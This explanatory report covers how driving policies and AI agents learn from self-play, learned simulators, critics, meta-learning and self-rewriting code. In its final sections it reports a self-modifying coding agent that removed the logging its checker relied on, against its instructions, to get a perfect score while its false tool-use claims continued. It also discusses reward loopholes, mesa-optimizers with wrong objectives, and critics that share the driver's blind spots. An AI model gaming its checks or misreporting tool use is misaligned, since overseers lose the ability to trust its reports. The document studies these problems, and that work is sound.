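A policy with perfect perception and realistic physics could still be dangerous among people, because self-play can settle on conventions that people don't follow. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow, unmarked road and must swerve to avoid a collision. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If the policy starts by swerving right 55% of the time, swerving right works 55% of the time among its copies and swerving left works 45% of the time. Training makes swerving right more common, which makes it work even more often, until every copy always swerves right. A policy that started at 45% would end up always swerving left.

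Both policies get a perfect score in self-play, but in a country where people swerve right, the second would hit almost everyone it met. The majority votes described earlier have the same weakness, because they also reward a model for giving the answer it already gives most often.

Chess and Go differ from driving because one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy in such a game is safe against any opponent. Strong self-play Go programs don't play perfectly, and people have found flaws in them. Drivers have to cooperate, so the right action depends on what other drivers expect.

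Gigaflow handles much of this through its reward formula, which favours driving in the lane's direction and stopping at red lights. These conventions come from people, although Gigaflow trains on no human driving data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They consider hand-written reward terms laborious and brittle, because it is hard to predict which ones will produce human-like driving.

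The Tartu experiment gives a clear example of a convention that the reward did not specify. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the yielding changed in only one scene, so there is no evidence that the policy used the line.

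Two such cars can work this out between themselves, but a human driver on either road would expect the main-road car to keep going while the side-road car waits. This habit can't be traced to a human example or a reward term. The researchers did not reward yielding at the line, and say they have yet to find a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded.

A written rule can leave loopholes. The Tartu policies lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so one policy sometimes went around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because their definition of a violation differed from CARLA's.

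These policies were much weaker than Gigaflow's, scoring about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had never trained on CARLA's maps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gigaflow's policy has the same habits. Gigaflow's policy committed hardly any red-light violations under what appears to be a very similar rule, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

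### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

Another remedy is to bring back some human data. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play close to a large model of human traffic, and Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. Their reward is deliberately simple, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

They first took 200 nine-second recordings of people driving Waymo's cars, 30 minutes in all, and trained a network to imitate them by behavioural cloning. They then froze this network, called the anchor, and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. Training minimized

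L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))].

Here L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, τ is the anchor, π_θ is the policy with weights θ, and o is what the car observes. E is an average over the situations the policy gets into while driving, and λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.075. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from the anchor's:

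D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a|o) · ln(τ(a|o)/π(a|o)), summed over the possible actions a.

If the anchor yields at a roundabout with probability 0.9 and enters with probability 0.1, a policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. A policy that yields half the time has a divergence of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and one that yields only 10% of the time has a divergence of about 1.76. The penalty is largest when the policy gives a very low probability to an action that a human would probably take. Because λ is small, the policy can still depart from the anchor when doing so earns enough extra reward.

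The policy needs that freedom because the anchor drives badly. In tests among recorded traffic, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the final policy did so in about 97%. The policy got most of its skill from self-play, and the human data mostly influenced which way of driving it settled on.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first among copies of themselves and then among vehicles that followed recorded human paths. They counted at-fault collisions only in the second test.

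| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded traffic | At-fault collisions among recorded traffic | Left the road among recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

When trained without human data, the self-play system had nearly three times as many collisions among recorded traffic as among copies of itself. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to its training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. By comparison, a model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

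The overall improvement was smaller. Total collisions among recorded traffic fell from 2.7% to 2.0%, but the car left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed safely hardly changed. Collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, possibly because recorded vehicles can't react and will drive into a car that waits where the original driver did not. But the at-fault collisions became less severe. Without human data, 23.3% of them involved a speed change of more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for a policy trained with it.

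The human data improved the policy's driving largely by slowing it down. The policy trained without human data finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the policy trained with it. The faster policy was off from the recorded driver by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres to the side. The experiment is therefore better evidence about speed than about conventions such as who gives way.

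The 30-minute figure also includes only the demonstrations. Self-play used maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, which came from the same Waymo dataset as the test scenes. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate of the policies trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

Recorded traffic is an imperfect stand-in for people. Policies trained directly against recordings were at fault in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes when driving among recorded traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. A low rate in recorded traffic can partly reflect practice with traffic that never responds. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to real roads.

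### Mixing in other kinds of traffic

Instead of using demonstrations, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the copies with road users and obstacles that follow fixed rules, including cars driven by formulas, jaywalking pedestrians, crashed vehicles and roadworks. The policy can't develop a private convention with the formula-driven cars because they don't learn.

Wu and colleagues' TerraZero policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. But the cars in that benchmark follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controls some of the traffic in TerraZero's training, so the score is weak evidence of how well the policy drives among people. Wu and colleagues also report that the policy learned to drive on the left without explicit supervision. However, the map gives each lane's direction and the reward penalizes driving against it, so the policy didn't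 have to discover that convention itself.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map. The map contains the junctions and lanes, but local habits are harder to get from it. For example, it doesn't show how large a gap local drivers leave at a roundabout.

A driving policy may not need to practise with copies of itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car among recorded and rule-based traffic with versions that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Average scores were about the same, even though the self-play versions received twice as many training updates.

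## How deployed driving systems train on their own logs and simulations

Gigaflow's policy ran only in simulation. A company with cars on public roads can also train on logs of what its software did in real traffic. Waymo's published design has a training loop for each source of data. This report calls them the fleet loop (Waymo's "outer learning loop") and the simulation loop (Waymo's "inner learning loop").

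Both loops use the same three systems. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic for it to drive in, and the Critic grades the driving. Waymo adapts one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each of these tasks, then distils each adapted version into a smaller one. The Simulator and Critic also have to be small, because they must process hundreds of millions of miles at a reasonable cost.

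### One event in the fleet loop

Suppose a driverless Waymo car is entering a roundabout when a cyclist appears from behind a van. The car brakes late and stops a metre from the bicycle. Waymo describes the steps that would follow such an event.

First, the Critic reviews the drive's log and flags the late braking. It examines millions of road miles a week, and Waymo has tuned it to catch traffic violations and uncomfortable braking as well as danger. Feedback from riders and local communities can also reveal problems.

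Next, Waymo generates better ways of handling the same situation and uses them as training data. Here the better drive might slow down earlier because the van hides part of the roundabout. The new Driver learns from drives that never took place, and Waymo doesn't explain how it generates them. To trace what the Driver learned, an auditor would need to know which model or person produced each one.

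Waymo then retrains the Driver and tests it in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the late braking is gone. Finally, Waymo decides whether to release the update. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates, with an internal steering committee and an internal Safety Board overseeing the decision.

Waymo says its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manually driven data, so most of the driving available to this loop is the Driver's own. But mileage alone doesn't determine what share of the training examples comes from that driving, because most miles are uneventful and the Critic picks out the exceptions.

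In the simulation loop, the Driver trains in the Simulator through reinforcement learning. The fleet loop starts from a real situation and generates only a better response, whereas the simulation loop can generate the situation too. This lets the Driver train on events the fleet has never encountered, but the Driver can also learn from simulated traffic that behaves unrealistically.

### Other companies' generators and judges

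Other developers combine logs and simulations differently. Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, described Tesla's approach in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. *openpilot 0.11* describes how comma.ai trains the software for its driver-assistance device. NVIDIA has published a tutorial for AlpaGym, its open-source training framework. *World Engine* (2026) is a research system that its developers also tested on Huawei's driving software.

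| System | What generates the training data | What judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fleet loop | The Driver on the road, plus improved alternatives | A learned Critic |
| Waymo, simulation loop | The Driver in the Simulator | A learned Critic |
| Tesla | Cars in the fleet, and possibly a learned simulator | Filters that select clips; a collision check is one proposed use of the simulator |
| comma.ai | The policy in a learned simulator | The same simulator, which supplies the action to imitate |
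| AlpaGym | The policy in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator | A hand-written reward formula |
| World Engine | Recorded failures, rebuilt and varied | A hand-written reward formula |

All the information in the Tesla row comes from company claims, without measured results. Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet produces far more driving data than the company could store, so it keeps only selected clips. It saves some when a trigger detects a particular situation and others when the model's prediction differs from what happened. The rare cases he showed came from people driving manually, so the driving system did not generate this part of Tesla's data.

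Elluswamy also showed a network that generates video for all eight of a car's cameras at once and responds to steering and braking. It can train on any kind of driving because it only has to learn the results of actions. Tesla uses it to rerun old failures with newer driving networks. In one example, the original car passed rather close to a pedestrian, and the newer network moved over earlier. Tesla can also alter a recording so that another car cuts across the car's path. He presented reinforcement learning in this simulator as something one could imagine doing, and did not claim that Tesla's current software learned that way.

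The policy in *openpilot 0.11* learned to drive in a simulator that is itself a trained model. The method builds on *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025). The developer, comma.ai, first trained the simulator, a world model with 2 billion weights, on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. The world model receives two seconds of past video and one second from later in the recording, and generates up to seven seconds in between.

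The later video shows where the human driver ended up. Suppose she waited at the roundabout and then entered, but the policy rolls half a metre too far. The world model generates the view from that position, together with the braking and steering that would still lead to the recorded ending. The policy trains to reproduce those actions, so it gets examples of recovering from its own mistakes, which plain behavioural cloning lacks.

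According to comma.ai, policies trained in its older, hand-coded simulators learned to exploit visual flaws in the simulated images. The company expects this to stop as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator, but reports no test of that claim. Part of its evidence for the new policy is that more users choose the mode in which the network controls speed, which measures preference, not safety. The company also believes its system is the first robot shipped to users after training entirely in a learned simulation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also uses a learned simulator, but trains with reinforcement learning.

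AlpaGym's reward function is much easier to inspect. The tutorial's starting formula takes progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and 0.01 times the distance from a recorded path. The default training method, GRPO, runs the policy several times on the same scene and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If three runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a fourth scores −9.2 because of a collision, the average is −1.7. Training then makes the actions in the first three runs more likely and those in the fourth less likely.

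This formula has no term for traffic lights. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything earns points for progress and loses them only for straying from the recorded path. NVIDIA recommends adding terms once such failures appear. *AXE* (2026) describes a planner, fine-tuned in AlpaSim, that can also drive through a red light, because its training labels leave out the state of traffic lights.

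The tutorial reports no performance results. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut another model's off-road rate in AlpaSim from 24% to 12%. This result makes the general approach plausible but does not measure AlpaGym's performance.

### World Engine's measured results

World Engine has the most detailed published results of these systems. Its developers trained a base policy to imitate about 50,000 recorded scenes from nuPlan, then had it plan a path through each scene while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. They selected 5,340 scenes, roughly one in ten, for further training because the policy did badly in them, mainly by hitting something or leaving the road.

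They rebuilt these scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. A second model generated new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, such as a car cutting in more sharply. The policy then trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of real and generated driving, with a reward for safety, progress and comfort. A penalty kept it close to the base policy so that its ordinary driving wouldn't get worse.

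The test used 288 difficult four-second scenes from recordings that the policy hadn't trained on. The policy succeeded in a scene if it didn't collide or leave the road.

| Further training | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare cases | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Replays of generated rare cases | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive rare cases, without generated traffic behaviour | 78.0% | 56.7 |
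| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 |

World Engine cut failures by more than half, from about 76 scenes to 32. One safety figure isn't enough to judge a driving system, though. Training on replays came close to the same success rate, but the car made much less progress and avoided some collisions by barely moving forward. Generated traffic behaviour also made the full system more cautious, raising success by 11 points while lowering progress by 9.

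The developers chose test scenes in which baseline models were likely to fail, which can make any policy that differs from the baseline look better than it is. This selection can't explain the whole gain, because further training on ordinary recordings lowered success rates. A more serious limitation is that the test ran in the same kind of simulator as the training. If the policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated traffic, it could have done so in the test too.

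World Engine also did better than a policy trained on all 103,000 recorded scenes. The claim that it matches training on at least ten times as much data is an extrapolation, since nobody trained a policy on that much.

The larger experiment began with a policy trained on 80,000 hours of driving by Huawei test cars and customers' vehicles. After training with World Engine, collisions in simulated cut-ins fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare situations fell by 15.8%. In ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%.

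On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the base policy needed one intervention, when another car began to merge into its lane, and the improved policy needed none. This is very little evidence. If the two policies were equally good, a single intervention would fall to the base policy half the time. A policy that needed an intervention every 67 km on average would still complete 200 km without one about 5% of the time.

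The developers ran the loop only once. When they repeated it on the smaller nuPlan policy, further rounds tended to make the policy unstable, possibly because it was too small to learn the corrections without losing earlier skills. They don't know whether larger policies would be more stable. The search for failures can find only the kinds that already occur in the recordings.

### Fixed weights between releases

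According to the companies' accounts of how they train their driving systems, individual cars do not change their own networks as they drive. People can easily get that impression from what Elon Musk told reporters about Tesla's cars in 2015: "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (quoted in Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot Learns*, 2015).

comma.ai trained the policy in the world model before releasing it to users in version 0.11. Waymo deploys an improved Driver only after the release decision. Waymo (2023) describes very heavy fog in San Francisco that had caused a temporary problem. The company tested the same situation with a newer software version, released shortly after the event, and reported that the car would now drive through. Tesla tests new networks on old failures, which also implies separate versions.

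These sources best support an account in which cars collect data, and the company trains a new version on its own computers and sends the new weights to the fleet in an update. They all place training before a release, and none describes a car updating its own weights on the road. But none explicitly states that the weights stay fixed inside the car.

A car with fixed weights can still change its behaviour within a drive, because its inputs change. The openpilot policy takes in the last two seconds of driving, so it can respond to a car that has just started to drift. Waymo updates its maps continuously, so the same Driver may act differently on a street whose map has changed. An investigator trying to reproduce a decision after a crash would therefore need the right checkpoint, the map and the recent sensor data.

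### Whether Waymo's three systems share blind spots

Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model, so a gap in that model could affect all three. For example, if the model often misses cyclists half hidden by a van at dusk, the Driver would brake late for them, the Critic might not flag the late braking in the log, and the Simulator might rarely generate such cyclists for testing.

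If the Critic and the simulated test share a gap, many more faults can get past both. Suppose the Driver has 1,000 faults and each check misses 5% of them. About two or three faults would get past both checks if their misses were unrelated, compared with 50 if both missed the same faults.

Waymo's foundation model also outputs structured information, such as lists of objects and the road layout. A program can use this to calculate how close the car came to a bicycle, instead of relying on a neural network's assessment of the drive. This works well in simulation, where the bicycle's position is known because the Simulator placed it there. In a log from the road, the list comes from a perception system, and if the bicycle is missing from it, the program can't calculate the distance.

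The second part is the onboard layer that checks planned paths. The company calls this layer independent, but in its 2025 description the foundation model produces signals for validating paths, so the layer may not be fully separate from the model.

The third part is the Critic, which Waymo says keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework". The Critic has an advantage because it examines an event afterwards, when the log includes any sudden stop, so it can flag late braking even if the Driver detected a cyclist too late. But if the car passes close to a cyclist whom neither system detects, there may be no sudden stop to flag.

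The Simulator also has more varied origins than the 2025 description suggests. In 2026 Waymo announced a simulation model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. It can generate scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Simulator is therefore less likely to have exactly the same gaps as the Driver, though engineers still have to decide which scenes to request.

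Waymo's arguments for its design also serve its business. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour it because of its long head start, and that its experience makes its argument more credible but doesn't settle the debate.

Waymo could largely settle whether the Critic shares the Driver's blind spots by publishing the Critic's error rates. It would need a set of driving faults found without the foundation model, for example through crash reports, rider complaints and human review of randomly chosen drives. It could then publish the share of these faults that the Critic missed and compare it with the Critic's miss rate on similar mistakes by human drivers. If the Critic missed 5% of the human mistakes but 20% of the Driver's, a shared blind spot would be a likely explanation. Testing a second critic, trained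 separately from the foundation model, on the same faults would show whether the common origin was the cause.

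## Learning how to learn

The driving systems described so far learn during training, before release. Meta-learning instead prepares a system to adapt later, like the driving policy that learns local driving habits in a new city from a few examples.

### A starting point chosen for adaptation

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known meta-learning method. "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model trained by gradient descent. MAML learns starting weights θ from which the model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

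The inner loop adapts a copy of the weights to one task:

θ' = θ − α∇L_task(θ).

This is an ordinary gradient step, written for all the weights at once, with α as the learning rate. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimizes

Σ L_task(θ'), summed over the training tasks.

This sum measures the loss after adaptation on new examples from each task, so memorizing the examples used for adaptation is not enough to lower it. The outer loop then changes θ to reduce the sum. This requires calculating how θ affects the result of the inner step, which takes an additional backward pass through the network.

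A policy with only one weight shows what this does. Let θ be the number of seconds that a car adds to a standard gap when it enters a roundabout. Drivers in one city leave a second more than the standard (c = +1), and drivers in another leave a second less (c = −1). The loss in each city is (θ − c)²/2, which has the slope θ − c, so one inner step gives

θ' = θ − α(θ − c).

The remaining error, θ' − c, is (1 − α)(θ − c), so the two losses after the step add up to (1 − α)²(θ² + 1), which is smallest at θ = 0. With α = 0.5, one step takes the car from 0 to +0.5 in the first city and to −0.5 in the second, and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 in both.

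The starting weight of 0 is wrong for both cities, and it does not show what the car will do after adapting. If the two cities had differed from the standard by three seconds instead of one, the best starting weight would still be 0, but one step would move it to +1.5 or −1.5.

In this example, ordinary training on both cities together would also give 0. The two methods give different results when one task is easier to adapt to. Suppose the loss in the second city is twice as steep, (θ + 1)². With α = 0.5, a single step in that city reaches exactly −1 from any start. MAML's best start is therefore +1, which already suits the first city, whereas ordinary training would give −1/3. Someone who tested the MAML car before it adapted would find it perfect in the first city and two seconds off in the second. They might reasonably reject it for the second city, even though one step would correct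 it completely.

An auditor of such a system needs the starting weights, the size and number of the inner steps, and the local examples. With these, she can repeat the adaptation and test the result. If a city has not yet supplied examples, she can only test how well the policy adapts to other cities.

The training history is also harder to keep. In the reinforcement learning version of MAML, each adapted copy of the policy must make new attempts at its task, and the outer loop trains on those attempts. Much of the training data therefore comes from temporary policies, which are lost unless someone saves them.

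### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A network can also learn a new task without changing its weights. As it runs, it computes temporary numbers called activations from its current input. A recurrent network carries some of these from one step to the next, which gives it a memory.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to use its memory as a learning algorithm. The network receives its observations, actions and rewards, and keeps its memory across several episodes in the same environment. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights only after a block of K episodes. Because training maximizes the total reward over the whole block, it favors exploring early and using what the network finds in later episodes.

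Suppose a car makes ten trips in a town with two routes, one of them permanently blocked, and earns one point for each trip on the open route. Choosing at random earns 5 points on average. Trying one route and then sticking to whichever works earns 9.5, because the car loses a point only when its first guess is wrong. Training a network to drive the car in many such towns favours the second strategy. The trained network will then turn left in one town and right in another with the same weights. Comparing the weights before and after the ten trips would show no difference, because everything the network learned about the town was in its activations.

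On small problems, Duan and colleagues' network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms that had been proved optimal in some sense. The method also worked on a navigation task that used camera images. Finn and colleagues reported better results with MAML than with recurrent learners on image classification from a few examples. Still, RL² matters because it shows that fixed weights do not rule out learning after deployment, provided the network's memory lasts long enough.

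Large language models do something similar. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of a new task, the model can often complete the next one, again with fixed weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most of these models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each part of the input collect information from the other parts.

A transformer can in principle learn from examples in its prompt by carrying out gradient descent in its activations. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the model must predict the number that goes with 4. The rule is y = 3x, so the answer is 12. Gradient descent can fit y = wx to the pairs by starting at w = 0 and minimizing half the squared error. The slope of the error at the start is −(1·3 + 2·6) = −15, so a step size of 0.1 raises w to 1.5 and the prediction for 4 to 6. A simplified attention layer can get the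 same 6 without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, weights the earlier answers by these products, and scales the sum by the step size: 0.1 × (4·1·3 + 4·2·6) = 6. A second step gives 9 and a third 10.5, so a stack of layers can approach the right answer.

This arithmetic shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports strong evidence that training does find them, at least in transformers made only of attention layers and trained on simple regression tasks like this one. Deeper networks learned a faster variant of gradient descent.

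Researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that it is a second-order method, which accounts for how the slope changes. In the example, the slope changes by 1² + 2² = 5 for each unit of w, so a second-order method can divide 15 by 5 and reach w = 3 in one step. Both methods reach the same answer, so telling them apart requires evidence about the intermediate steps.

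The larger uncertainty is how much of this applies to a language model reading ordinary text. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that it is hard even to define what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general. In linear regression, a researcher can write down each step of gradient descent and look for it in the activations, but nobody has an equally clear formula for learning a translation style from three examples. An auditor can at least read the prompt and rerun the model with one example removed.

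### Whether a learned procedure could have its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a risk that arises if training can produce a network that runs a learning procedure: that procedure might optimize for something other than what the trainers intended. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches for weights that give a low loss. A trained network is a mesa-optimizer if it also runs a search, looking through options for those that best meet some objective. An image classifier normally isn't one, because although training optimized it for low error, it doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture.

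Suppose training rewards a self-driving car for avoiding collisions, and keeping as far as possible from other vehicles always prevents them in the simulator. A mesa-optimizer whose objective was to maximize that distance would get a perfect score. On a crowded street, it might drive onto the sidewalk to get farther from other vehicles.

A policy that brakes whenever a dashboard light is on has also learned the wrong thing, but its mistakes follow a fixed pattern. A network that searches for ways to meet the wrong objective could take actions nobody saw during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask what conditions lead training to produce optimizers, and what objectives those optimizers will have.

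In the regression experiments, small transformers seem to learn procedures that reduce an error step by step. Training penalized that same error, so the experiments are not evidence of a conflicting objective. The RL² network earns reward in new environments, but it might do so by pursuing reward or by following habits that usually lead to it, so this result doesn't settle whether the network has its own objective. Bad behaviour alone wouldn't prove that a network has one either, since distributional shift or a mistake in the reward formula can produce the same behaviour.

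### Learning rules found by machine

MAML learns a network's starting weights but leaves gradient descent unchanged. A more ambitious approach is to learn the rule that updates the network. In Gigaflow, that rule was the PPO formula, which people had written. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning to find a rule instead.

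*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* is a Google DeepMind paper published in *Nature*. Its abstract, reprinted by Briefly, describes a population of agents that learn in many complex environments. The outer loop uses their accumulated experience to improve the rule each agent uses to update its policy and predictions. The abstract claims that the resulting rule surpassed all existing ones on Atari, a standard set of video games.

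One reader's *Paper Notes* on the article (2026) give the Atari score as 13.86, an average over the middle half of the results. The rule also worked on three benchmarks that were not used to discover it, and a version trained on more varied environments did even better. Similarly, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reported that a rule trained only on toy environments achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari. A learned rule can be useful well beyond the tasks that produced it. All of these tests were in games, though, where an agent can fail any number of times with little consequence.

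PPO is easy to audit at this level. Anyone who reads the formula can work out that, with Gigaflow's settings, raising an action's probability by more than 20% gains nothing. The evidence about the discovered rule is less direct. Oh and colleagues observed the rule at work, as one would study a trained network, and found that its predictions reflect upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's own choices will be. An auditor cannot tell from such observations what the rule will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

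Machine discovery can also produce readable rules. According to the summary *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on language models, to search for learning algorithms for games with hidden information. Its discoveries include VAD-CFR, a new variant of a known family of algorithms. The summary describes the discovered mechanisms as non-intuitive, but AlphaEvolve outputs program code, so an expert can at least read it line by line.

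### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes a "self-edit", the text for its own next update. In the main experiment, the model reads a short passage and lists statements that follow from it. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on these statements and the passage. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

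The outer loop trains the model to write more useful self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the researchers kept the one that improved the copy's answers most. They trained the model to produce text like the self-edits they had kept, then repeated the process once. They had first tried PPO and GRPO, but training was unstable with both.

The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly when it studied one passage at a time and when it studied 200 together.

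| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage hardly helped, so restating the material matters a lot. With single passages, learning to write better statements added another 7.3 points. This made a model with 7 billion weights about as good as GPT-4.1, a much larger model, at writing study material. With 200 passages, this learning added only 2.8 points, or about 27 of the 974 questions.

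A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The self-edit specified settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After training, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so these figures mean 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all of them.

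SEAL has two practical weaknesses. As the model learned new passages, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. The method is also slow, because testing each self-edit requires training and examining a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Testing the main experiment's 500 self-edits one at a time would take four to six hours.

An auditor can read every self-edit in plain English, which is far more than most training methods offer. But the text is only the input to the update, and the resulting changes to the weights are still hard to interpret. The reward also depends on the exact version of the model, since a self-edit that helps one checkpoint may not help the next. An auditor therefore also needs the checkpoint to find out why the loop kept a particular self-edit.

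The judge in this loop checks answers to questions, not whether the statements in a self-edit are true. A self-edit with nine true statements and one false one can still be selected for the training set if no question covers the false one. A person reading it might catch the false statement, but only by checking it against the passage.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. Both the original project and the follow-up limit self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. This keeps the self-edits readable.

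### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some systems change their own source code. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program around it that supplies tools, instructions and a way of working. The agent rewrites this program, while the weights of the language model stay frozen. Each iteration has four steps:

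1. Select a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose an improvement and make the change in its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

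The last step lets the search recover from setbacks. Among the ancestors of the best agent, two had scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks. The improvements were ones a programmer might make, such as a tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best result. They also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the rewritten one solved 59.5%.

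Selection probably inflates some of these scores, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky on the tasks used to rank them. On Polyglot, a second benchmark, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used for ranking, but 30.7% of the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both, and the rise to 30.7% on the full set is the better estimate of the improvement.

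In a separate run, an agent gamed its evaluation. The researchers wanted to stop the language model from claiming to have used a tool when it hadn't, and a checker searched the agent's logs for signs of these false claims. The agent removed the logging that the checker relied on, although its instructions said to leave the logging alone. It got a perfect score after only two modifications, but the false claims continued. Another agent made real progress but scored lower. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and report that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

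The episode also shows the advantage of readable changes. The researchers could find the deleted logging in the record of code edits, which would have been much harder if the same trick had been spread over millions of weights. Chen and colleagues likewise note that people can inspect the program around a model from outside. But people cannot tell from the code alone whether a new tool will help, because that depends on how the frozen model uses it.

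Work from 2026, including *The Self-Improvement Problem*, suggests that better testing won't entirely remove the difficulty of verifying self-improving systems. That paper argues from the theory of computation that any evaluator is limited in what it can certify about the changes a system makes to itself. Searching for good changes instead of certifying them does not avoid these limits if the proposed changes can adapt to the evaluator.

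The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that determined what it should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step part of the editable code. Over 100 iterations on two kinds of task at once, their agents added a record of past scores and a file of notes on which changes had worked. In one note, an agent recorded that an earlier version was too harsh in reviewing research papers and that a later one overcorrected. An auditor can read these notes, but the agent's explanations of its results may be wrong.

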